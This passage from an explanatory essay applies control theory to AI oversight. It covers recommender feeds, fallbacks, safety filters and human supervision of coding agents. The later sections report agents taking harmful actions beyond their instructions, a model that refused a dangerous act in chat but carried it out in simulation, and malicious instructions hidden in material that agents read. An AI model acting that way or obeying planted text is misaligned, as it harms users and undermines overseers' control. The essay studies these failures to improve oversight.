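and adds nothing if the group is ahead of schedule. This is proportional control with gain *γ*. Other researchers first proposed it as a rule of thumb, and later work derived it from an optimisation problem. It suits the task because the platform can count its own recommendations exactly and at once. The invented benefits office could spread its 100 monthly audits over different regions in the same way. Choosing the monthly target is harder, because that depends on how users and creators respond over months.

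### Experiments on real feeds

In 2023, researchers published a series of experiments run on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both platforms, collaborated on the research and funded it, according to Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The experiments reduced reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources, removed political advertisements or replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed. None of these changes detectably affected polarisation, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. However, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) notes that ranking and reshare features strongly affected what political content users saw and engaged with. In the terms of the model, the experiments changed *u* without detectably changing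 *x*.

Later researchers worked without the platforms' help, as in the search-engine experiment. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, which made up about a tenth of the average feed. The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension reordered the feeds for the last seven. The team had released its detailed results in 2024 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

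Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

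Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer trial with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. A control group kept its normal feeds. The others received one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting constructive posts, adding reliable news or showing political content likely to interest both parties. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, whereas it had widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the team found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

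The effect is statistically significant but very small. The sample leaned towards Democrats, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and just 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the team found no sign that dropouts biased the comparison.

### Comparing the measurements with the models

On X, milder content made people warmer and harsher content made them colder, as the equations predict. The results from chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram are harder to explain. These feeds removed engagement ranking altogether, and a model in which such ranking drives people to extremes implies that users should have drifted back. Stray and colleagues report that another study, which switched users between algorithmic and chronological feeds, also found no change in affective polarisation (hostility between supporters of opposing parties).

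The engagement term fits the evidence less well. If people engage only with what they agree with, a recommender that moderates their views must lose some of their attention. In the six-month trial, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues concede that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them. This matters because the reward for agreement drives the simulated users to extremes.

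The X experiment does not yet test whether the one-user model predicts the right size of effect, because no one has measured where posts belong on the model's stance scale. The experiment reduced hostile posts by 91%, which replaced nearly a tenth of the feed. With an anchor of 0.3 and hostile posts at a stance of 0 degrees, the model predicts 3.7 degrees of extra warmth if the replacement posts are at 50 degrees, and 2.2 if they are at 30. Both predictions lie inside the measured interval, so the model would fit the result either way.

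The two halves of the X experiment allow a slightly stricter check of whether the effect is proportional to the change in exposure, as it would be in a linear model. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other 23% more, yet their feelings changed by similar amounts. Adding hostile posts may therefore have a larger effect, relative to the change in exposure, than removing them. However, the intervals are wide enough to allow a change of 4 degrees in the first group and 1 in the second, which would be proportional.

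The time scale is more informative. An anchored opinion responds quickly to a new feed and then levels off, while an opinion with no anchor keeps drifting. Seven days of treatment on X changed feelings by about 2 degrees, and several months in the larger trial changed them by 1.5. If both trials measured the same kind of response, most of it happened within about a week, and the anchored model is the better one. The comparison is loose because the trials changed feeds in different ways and measured slightly different feelings. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment ended, so they could not tell how long the effect lasted.

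Very few of the models' parameters come from real users. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) cites extensive empirical support for the idea that people influence one another while staying attached to their initial views, but the classical model behind it dates from 1990 and has no term for a recommender. Mariano and Frasca chose the strengths of anchors, friendships and links between topics for their simulations and fixed the pull of recommended content at 1. The field experiments cannot supply these numbers directly, because they mainly measured feelings about parties, while the models describe opinions on topics.

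The closest thing to a direct test is a pair of controlled laboratory experiments described in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. One checked a ranking model's assumptions about behaviour, and the other confirmed the model's prediction that personalisation and rewards for engagement together increase polarisation. The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they do not establish how strong it is on a platform where people are also influenced by friends, newspapers and settled views.

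### What simple models are for

De Pasquale and colleagues reply that their simulations are "intentionally simple". They want to show that even very simple feedback between users and recommenders can produce instability and amplification, and they do not claim to forecast the behavior of a particular platform. They also list the scarcity of validated models and of data that follow people over time among the field's main problems.

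The reply is fair for some purposes. Designers can learn without a forecast that an objective can reward extremism without limit, or that a creator whom a few people value highly may leave, and they can then look for these mechanisms.

A simple model can also mislead about which mechanism matters, because small changes in its assumptions alter the result. In De Pasquale and colleagues' model, all users go to extremes under an engagement-seeking recommender. In Davidson and Ye's simulations, which include likes, viewing time and viral content, neutral populations polarise more easily, already polarised populations do not become more polarised, and viral content reduces polarisation. A regulator deciding whether to restrict viral posts would need to measure the real population's parameters to know which of these modelled populations it resembles.

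Control theorists could start to answer this question with existing data. They could estimate how fast feelings respond from the daily statistics that Piccardi and colleagues have published, along with the answers people gave while reading their feeds. They could then predict the result of a new trial before running it. Stray and colleagues have already predicted, without giving a number, that the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because people influence one another. In the model, with an anchor of 0.5 and a pull from neighbours of 1, changing everyone's feed would move opinions about two thirds further than changing one person's. An experiment could test whether that is roughly right by altering the feeds of whole groups of friends and, for comparison, those of isolated individuals.

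## Choosing interventions: limits, fallback and rollback

A manager who knows that something is wrong, and roughly how people will respond, still has to choose what to do. Suppose again that the model in the invented benefits office issues 300 denials a month by itself and officials decide the other 300 flagged claims. The managers could move the threshold, but they also have at least seven other options.

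| Lever | In the invented office | Speed | Reach | Can the managers reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an action | Hold back one denial letter | Seconds | One claim | Yes, by releasing the letter |
| Throttle | Allow at most five automatic denials a day | Minutes | All automatic denials, sound or not | Yes, though a queue will have formed |
| Hand over to a person | Send claims with irregular incomes to officials | Minutes to order, days to decide | Claims that someone can describe in advance | Yes |
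| Restore an old version | Reinstall last year's model | Hours, if the office kept it | All later claims | Yes |
| Retrain | Train the model again on audited claims | Weeks or months | All later claims, in ways that are hard to predict | Only if the office kept the earlier version |
| Change staff rules | Have officials decide before they see the recommendation | Weeks | Every claim that officials decide | Slowly, because habits last |
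| Suspend | Stop automatic denials | Hours | Everything the model decides | Yes, once officials have cleared the backlog |

The fast interventions mostly stop bad decisions without removing their cause. Retraining and new staff rules can remove the cause but take weeks, so managers often need both kinds, such as holding doubtful letters today and retraining the model by the summer.

### Why an off switch is rarely enough

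In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby works out how many different responses a regulator needs. He describes regulation as a game played on a table. A disturbance determines the row, the regulator sees the row and chooses a column, and the cell where they meet holds the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. Two disturbances that get the same response therefore lead to different outcomes, so the regulator needs a different response to each disturbance to keep the outcome the same.

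Suppose a regulator has 3 responses to 12 kinds of disturbance, and a given response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. The regulator can then produce any one outcome against at most 3 disturbances, so covering all 12 takes at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 kinds of outcome. If only one kind is acceptable, the regulator fails against at least 9 disturbances.

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "only variety can destroy variety". It follows from the arrangement of the table, so no new device can overcome it. But the law gives only a minimum, and an office that has 12 levers may still choose the wrong one.

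An off switch provides only two responses, on and off, so against the same 12 disturbances it leaves at least 6 kinds of outcome. In the invented office, the disturbances might include a faulty model update, a new rule on entitlement, corrupted data from the tax authority, a factory closure and a wave of false claims. Suspending the model is a good response to the faulty update, but during a factory closure it gives officials more work when they are already busy.

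Ashby also considered cases in which the environment absorbs some of the variety, so that one response has the same result against several disturbances. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum falls to 12 ÷ (3 × *k*). Switching off a machine often works this way. A stopped lift is in much the same state whatever was wrong with it, and people can take the stairs. Suspending the office's model also produces the same outcome whatever the fault, but the queue of people waiting for money then grows.

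A regulator also needs information. Ashby showed that its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. If the monthly figures show managers only whether denials are high or low, managers can use them to choose between at most two responses, however many are available. Officials who read individual files can distinguish far more situations, which is a reason to let them choose some responses. Chin and colleagues include requisite variety among their conditions for control and add that it also depends on how often a controller can intervene.

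### Forbidding events in time

An intervention is useless if it comes too late. For processes that change through discrete events, Ramadge and Wonham's theory shows how to find the last point at which a supervisor can still act.

The engineer first describes the process as an automaton, which is a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. The engineer then marks each event as controllable or uncontrollable and specifies which histories, or sequences of events, are permitted. A supervisor can enforce the specification only if

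*K*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

*L* contains every history the process can produce, *K* contains the permitted ones and all their beginnings, and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) gives the condition in essentially this form. It requires that whenever an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted history, the resulting history is also permitted.

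The supervisor must also be able to observe enough of the system. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the theorem that a supervisor can produce exactly the permitted behaviour if and only if that behaviour is both controllable and observable. Behaviour is observable, roughly, if the supervisor never has to treat two histories differently when they look the same to it.

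Suppose the invented office adopts the rule "no denial without review". It can send a claim to the live model, which has its own connection to the letter printer, or send a copy of the claim to a separate installation that can only return a recommendation. The current live version waits for an official's review before it denies anything, but the vendor can replace it at any time with a version that does not wait. The office cannot disable the vendor's update or a denial by the new version, so both are uncontrollable.

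| State of a claim (invented office) | Controllable events | Uncontrollable events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Received | Send to live model (to B); send a copy (to E) | None that matters | Stays |
| B. In the old live version, unreviewed | Official reviews (to F) | Vendor updates the model (to C) | Removed second |
| C. In the new live version, unreviewed | Official reviews (to F) | Model denies (to D) | Removed first |
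| D. Denied without review | None | None | Forbidden |
| E. In the separate copy, unreviewed | Official reviews (to F) | Vendor updates the model (stays in E) | Stays |
| F. Reviewed | Official approves or denies | None that matters | Stays |

*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) reviews the standard algorithm, which repeatedly removes states where the condition fails until no such states remain. It also removes states that the process can no longer reach or from which it can no longer finish.

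Nobody has broken the rule yet in state C, but an uncontrollable event leads from C to D, so C must be removed. B must also be removed because an update leads from it to a removed state. State A stays because the event that leads to B is controllable. The supervisor therefore forbids sending any claim to the live model, three events before the denial it is meant to prevent. An official who waited for the update would have to finish every open review before the new version acted.

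Claims can still go through the separate copy, which the vendor can update as often as it likes without notifying the supervisor.

The office could also make one of the dangerous events controllable. It might sign a contract that forbids updates without its consent, or send all letters through a print queue that it can stop. Either change would make the live model usable again. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can force events as well as forbid them. The live model would also be usable if the office could force a disconnection after an update and before the first denial.

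Sometimes the algorithm removes every state, including the first. The only way to keep the rule is then not to start the process.

### Switching to a safe fallback

Many processes approach a limit gradually, and engineers protect them with run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

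Run-time assurance adds a monitor and a backup controller to a main controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network or a human pilot. The monitor watches the system and the main controller's commands. The backup, which is simple enough to verify, takes over shortly before the system reaches a state in which the backup could no longer keep it safe. In the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches fully from one controller to the other. Engineers can then improve the main controller without verifying the monitor and the backup again.

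The monitor cannot wait for the limit itself. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but it is going to. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish allowed states, in which the car has not hit the wall, from safe states, in which it can still stop. A car is safe if

speed² ≤ 2 × braking × distance

At 20 metres a second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres. The monitor has to switch before then.

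An office can also wait too long to switch to its fallback. Suppose the invented office will miss the legal time limit if more than 900 flagged claims are waiting, and that repairing a faulty model takes four months. Its fallback is to suspend automatic denials and have officials decide every flagged claim. If 600 flagged claims arrive each month and officials can decide only 450, the queue grows by 150 a month, or 600 during the repair. The fallback is therefore safe only if 300 or fewer claims are waiting when it starts. With 400 waiting, the office has broken no rule and the model may be working well, but it is too late to suspend automatic denials safely. The monitor therefore has to track the queue and the number of officials as well as the error rate.

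*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly criticizes existing filters for vehicles because they check mainly for immediate dangers, such as collisions, and don't check whether the vehicle can still complete its mission with its remaining budget.

The designer must also decide when to switch back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the state is safe again, which can cause rapid switching. A latched system waits for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. The office needs a latch because stopping the model also stops the automatic denials, so the error rate will look fine even though the fault is still there.

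Auto GCAS is a recovery controller, which deals with an emergency in seconds and then hands back control. Because claims keep arriving, the office needs a reversionary controller, which continues the whole task in a simpler way.

Any monitor will sometimes intervene needlessly, and the harm this does depends on the fallback. Lift doors that reopen for nobody delay passengers by a few seconds, while a needless suspension in the invented office delays hundreds of claims. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

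Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller can do the whole job. If a plain checklist flagged claims nearly as well as the model, the office should use the checklist. They also warn that the guarantees no longer hold if the real system differs significantly from the engineers' description of it, which is a much greater worry for a benefits office than for an aircraft.

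### Safety filters for conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose extending these filters to conversations between people and generative models. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The seemingly harmless advice to take a bowl could lead the child to put a metal one in the microwave. A filter that looked ahead would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

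The proposed filter has three parts:

- The fallback policy tries only to avoid catastrophe and ignores how useful the conversation is.
- The safety monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the person safe after the reply that the model proposes.
- The intervention scheme lets the reply through if it passes the check and replaces it if not.

People's reactions play the same role here as uncontrollable events in Ramadge and Wonham's theory. The designer specifies a set of reactions to plan for. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the monitor is accurate and the conversation starts in a safe state, no reaction in that set can lead to a failure, whatever the model proposes.

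This set is hard to choose. If it includes everything a person could do, the filter will block most advice, because someone could misuse almost any of it, but excluding reckless behaviour means the guarantee does not cover reckless people. The guarantee also applies only to failures that the AI can infer, and Bajcsy and Fisac note that a chatbot may not detect the psychological harm it causes. A weak fallback makes the filter intervene more often. Because the learned parts are only approximate, Bajcsy and Fisac expect statistical assurance at best for the foreseeable future, which does not rule out rare disasters.

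Bajcsy and Fisac did not build such a filter in 2024, but they and others did a year later. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes it and criticizes most guardrails on generative models for only refusing to act, which can be dangerous. For example, a program can cause a crash by refusing to steer as a car approaches an obstacle.

A small language model trained in a driving simulator, using the later consequences of each action, reached the goal safely in 77% of runs. The best of five general-purpose models without this training did so in just under 40%, and a filter with access to the simulator's exact state did so in 85%.

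One result supports acting early. The team paired a monitor that checked only the next step with a separate recovery policy that performed well when it drove the whole way. Safe arrivals barely improved, because the monitor often raised the alarm too late for recovery. However, the team's own monitor was overconfident. It detected only 56% of the actions after which its fallback would fail, so it did not meet the theorem's accuracy requirement.

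The other tests are weaker evidence. In a shopping task, the filter kept the basket within budget in seven of eight cases, the same as GPT-4o without special training. In a driving task, safe arrivals rose from 45% to 64% when the filter gave advice, but the advice went to another language model rather than a human driver. The team also told the filter which manoeuvre was correct, so it only had to word the advice persuasively.

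Pandya and colleagues also acknowledge that their filter enforces one fixed rule and needs a reliable simulator for training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) addresses the first limitation with robot filters that accept constraints in ordinary language. The filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on two tasks when the filters worked from images.

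A model can act differently from what it says, so its actions need to be checked directly. *SayDo* (2026) compares the safety of models in chat and in control of a simulated robot. One model refused in every chat to light a candle under a curtain, but lit it in every simulator run. An office that tests its model by asking how it would treat a claim could be misled in the same way.

Some harm builds up over many replies, none of which is dangerous alone. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) studies emotional dependence on a chatbot. It divides the relationship into five stages, from using the chatbot as a tool to letting it replace other people. The proposed system estimates the stage from the user's messages and allows a type of reply only if some sequence of later replies would keep the risk of reaching the last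 stage below a limit, such as 5% over eight turns.

In simulated conversations of 30 turns, a chatbot designed to resemble those in use by mostly flattering or agreeing brought 68% of users to the last stage. The new system reduced this to 2.7% when it planned two turns ahead, but a simple filter that considered only the latest message did equally well. Planning seven turns ahead reduced it to 0.2% but made replies slightly less helpful. Planning ahead helped most when the fallback, which was to direct people towards human company, worked poorly.

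These percentages depend on the simulation. Picano and Niyato took some of its rates from published research but found no published figure for how fast users normally become more dependent, so they assumed one. The argument for looking further ahead when the fallback is weak is more convincing than any of the numbers, because it follows from the same reasoning as the car's braking distance.

### Where these methods fail

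All these methods start from a list of possible events. Ashby takes his table as given, a supervisor covers only the events in its automaton, and a safety filter accounts only for the reactions its designer thought of. But institutions keep encountering events that nobody listed, such as a court ruling that invalidates the review procedure. Adding an uncontrollable event called "anything else" doesn't help, because it could lead from any state to a forbidden one, and the algorithm would then remove every state.

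A partial remedy is to keep some interventions that work without a diagnosis. If the invented office holds all denial letters for a day, it can stop any fault that someone notices within that day, even if no one foresaw it.

The invented office also loses its fallback if, after a quiet year, it keeps only enough officials to decide the usual 300 flagged claims a month. Suspending automatic denials then adds 300 claims a month to the queue, which passes 900 in the fourth month even if it starts empty. The office can therefore no longer suspend the model safely from any state. To stay within the limit during a four-month repair, starting with an empty queue, it needs enough officials to decide at least 375 claims a month.

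Those officials also need to stay in practice, because people who have spent two years confirming recommendations may struggle to decide a claim from scratch. The office could have them decide 75 of the model's claims each month without its help, which would use exactly the spare capacity and provide audit data. But the office would pay for this every month and benefit mostly in an emergency, so it is an obvious target for cuts. An old version of the model can also become useless as a fallback, because it applies rules that have since changed.

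Finally, rollback restores the software but does not undo the harm already done. The managers can reinstall an old model within hours. But if they learn of a faulty update only from the first appeal rulings, it will already have issued 1,200 denials, and back payments in June do not recover a home that someone lost in March. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day but could not take back the advice the flattering version had given. Picano and Niyato's measure of harm accounts for this by counting a conversation as harmful once it reaches the last stage, even if the user later recovers.

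Managers should therefore consider whether they can undo the harm as well as reverse the lever. If a mistake delays a claim by a few days, they can correct it afterwards and retrain the model. If someone could lose their home, they need a lever that works before the letter goes out, such as a hold or a review by an official. After any rollback, the office should also reopen the claims that the faulty version decided, which it can do only if it was already recording which version decided each claim before anything went wrong.

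## The human supervisor

A fallback, a rollback or a hold on a letter protects people only if someone notices a problem and acts in time. Organisations usually give that job to a person, and some laws require them to. The job is hard because the person has to catch mistakes by a system that is usually right.

### Five tasks

*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) gives the classic description of the supervisor's job. A supervisor plans, teaches the computer by giving it commands, monitors how it carries them out, discovers when it has failed or finished, intervenes in emergencies, and learns from experience. People monitor a system largely to discover failures, so monitoring and discovering can be treated as one task, which leaves five.

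| Task | In the invented benefits office | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Managers decide which errors to tolerate and how many claims officials can review | Nobody matches the number of flags to the number of officials |
| Instruct | Managers set the model's threshold and the rules for a review | "Review carefully" does not tell an official what to check |
| Monitor | Officials compare the model's recommendation with the file | They read the recommendation and skim the file |
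| Intervene | An official overrules the model, or a manager suspends it | Overruling takes a written justification and agreeing takes one click |
| Learn | Officials hear how appeals against their denials ended | The rulings go to the managers, months later |

All five tasks depend on the supervisor's process model, and Sheridan distinguishes how specific that model is from how correct it is. He measures knowledge by how far a person has narrowed the possibilities. Someone who is sure which of four states a system is in has two bits of knowledge, even if the system is in another state. Calibration is the match between a person's beliefs and the truth. An official who is certain that every recommendation is sound has a lot of knowledge by Sheridan's measure but may be badly calibrated. Sheridan adds that, under the rules of probability, no evidence can raise a probability that someone has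 set to zero. An official this certain would have to explain away every successful appeal.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job creates new problems for the person who does the rest. Designers leave operators the tasks they could not automate, and add the tiring work of watching the machine. Operators stop practising skills they will need when the machine fails, so they need more training than before.

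The invented office shows why a better model is harder to supervise. Suppose the model recommends 300 denials a month and six officials review 50 each. If 60 are wrong, each official sees ten wrong recommendations on average, or one in five. If only 6 are wrong, each sees one in 50. An official who agreed with everything would then be right 98% of the time and would get almost no practice at spotting mistakes.

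The better model may still be the better choice. If officials caught 50 of the worse model's 60 errors and none of the better model's 6, the worse model would lead to 10 wrongful denials and the better one to 6. The danger is that a faulty update could later take the better model back to 60 errors a month, when officials have got used to agreeing with it.

The number of flags matters as much as their quality. The six officials have 600 review hours a month, so they can spend an hour on each of 600 flagged claims. If the managers lower the threshold and the model flags 3,000 claims, the officials have 12 minutes for each. An official can check income records and telephone the claimant in an hour, but in 12 minutes can only read the model's summary and look for something obviously odd.

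If a proper review takes 45 minutes, the office can do 800 a month. Reviewing 3,000 claims properly would take 2,250 hours and nearly four times the staff. The managers could instead have officials review the 800 claims with the highest scores and pay the rest. Spreading the available hours over all 3,000 would probably be worse for claimants, even though it would look more thorough in an annual report. The extra 2,200 claims have lower scores, so a larger share of them come from people who are entitled to their money, and those people would get a hurried review.

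### One dangerous command among many

Supervisors of AI agents face the same problem at higher speed. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve commands before running them. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several subscription plans to "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and allows the rest.

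Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two arrangements. The experiment is a vendor's evidence for its own decision, since Anthropic sells Claude Code and reports that auto mode helps teams produce more.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

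The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, which is a poor rate for a safeguard in any safety-critical industry. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked all but 6 of the commands the testers refused, along with 800 they approved.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

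The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the check. They refused about 15% of the commands that it blocked but only 5% of those that it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Having a tester review every command in addition to the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

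Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when each command appeared, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

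With over a thousand testers, the overall rate has a margin of error of only about two percentage points either way. The study is therefore good evidence that people who click through prompts on a project that isn't theirs rarely notice a dangerous one. It is weaker evidence about developers protecting their own work. Having more to lose should make them more careful than the testers, but having nobody evaluating them should make them less careful. The study did not test trained reviewers who see a few important decisions a day.

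A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would catch 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, reports that in the company's own use the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and still advises people to review changes to it themselves.

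The software developer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant approvals. But he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security results. He worries most about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as directions to install a harmful package before running tests. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage, which protects people even when every reviewer misses the attack.

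### What people do with permission prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic thinks many of them do so by reflex. The approval rate alone is not enough to show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3 in 100 prompts deserved refusal.

Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. This suggests that people pay more attention to a few larger decisions than to many small ones. However, users may reject a harmless plan because they want a different design, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

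Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that automatically approve certain commands. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It looked for harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for and that were at least as serious as damage to a live system. Such actions occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, these sessions had real consequences, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it does not give the overall rate of harm in each mode.

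### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run with every action approved automatically more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

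Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good supervision means being able to intervene when it matters, and laws that require a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Worsening supervision could produce the same figures. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 of every 100 turns on easy tasks and 30 of every 100 on hard ones, and users interrupt only when it has gone wrong. Over 100 turns, a beginner who interrupts 5 times on easy tasks catches half the mistakes, while an experienced user who interrupts 9 times on hard tasks catches fewer than a third. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be taking on harder work, and that its default settings pushed beginners towards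 approving each step. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

Users interrupt agents for several reasons, not only to prevent a failure. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

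Data from Anthropic's other customers add to the doubt. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, so people supervise least closely where the work is hardest to check. This need not be carelessness, because approving each step is less practical when there are many. The agent partly makes up for the gap by asking questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That helps when the agent is unsure, but it doesn't prevent mistakes the agent makes confidently.

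The usage data show that people change how they supervise, but not whether they get better at it, because nobody counted the mistakes they missed. Researchers could test this by planting the same mistakes in the work that new and experienced users supervise, then comparing how many each group stops and how quickly. Software is also a favourable case for watching and interrupting, because people can test code before releasing it, whereas an official can't test a denial letter before sending it.

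### Do agents wear down their supervisors?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervision is getting worse, partly because "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more plans, commands and explanations than anyone can read, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because they do less of the work themselves, they lose skill and a sense of what normal work looks like, and beginners may never acquire either.

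Mitchell and colleagues describe another feedback loop, which runs through training. Developers often train and judge models by whether users approve of the results. A tired supervisor approves quickly, especially if the explanation is fluent. If training counts those approvals as successes, the next model will produce more confident summaries and simpler plans, which are easier to approve without thought, even if nobody intends this. The flattering version of GPT-4o arose similarly, when OpenAI rewarded answers that users liked.

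Decades of research on automation support the claim that people who only watch a system lose track of what it is doing. The results from the planted commands are consistent with attention fading within a session. The evidence is weaker that recent AI causes a lasting loss of skill. For that claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. They present the training loop as a possibility.

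They also answer three objections:

- People will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act, often in the middle of a long plan.
- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that reading explanations takes the same attention that long use of agents wears down, and that a wrong explanation can mislead.
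- Better-aligned models will make supervision unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that approval from worn-down supervisors is a poor signal for training them.

The second reply is the most persuasive, because a ten-page explanation of each claim would be little use to the hypothetical office if officials had only 12 minutes to read it. The first is less convincing. The usage data show that people adapt, but it is still unclear whether they adapt well.

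Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies and recommend using several together. Applied to the invented office, the main ones would look like this:

| Remedy | In the invented office | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Commit first | An official records a decision before seeing the recommendation | Every claim needs a full review |
| Batch review | An official reviews related decisions together | A mistake that runs through the whole batch may look normal |
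| Planted errors | Managers slip known mistakes into the files and count how many officials catch | It takes time, and a planted denial must never reach a claimant |
| Breaks and rotation | Officials alternate between reviewing and other work | More handovers |
| Unaided practice | Officials regularly decide claims without the model | Slower decisions |
| Separate roles | Nobody who gains from a denial reviews it | A small office may lack the staff |
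| Tracking reviewers | Managers look for shorter reviews with unchanged approval rates | It is workplace surveillance, and officials may leave files open to look thorough |

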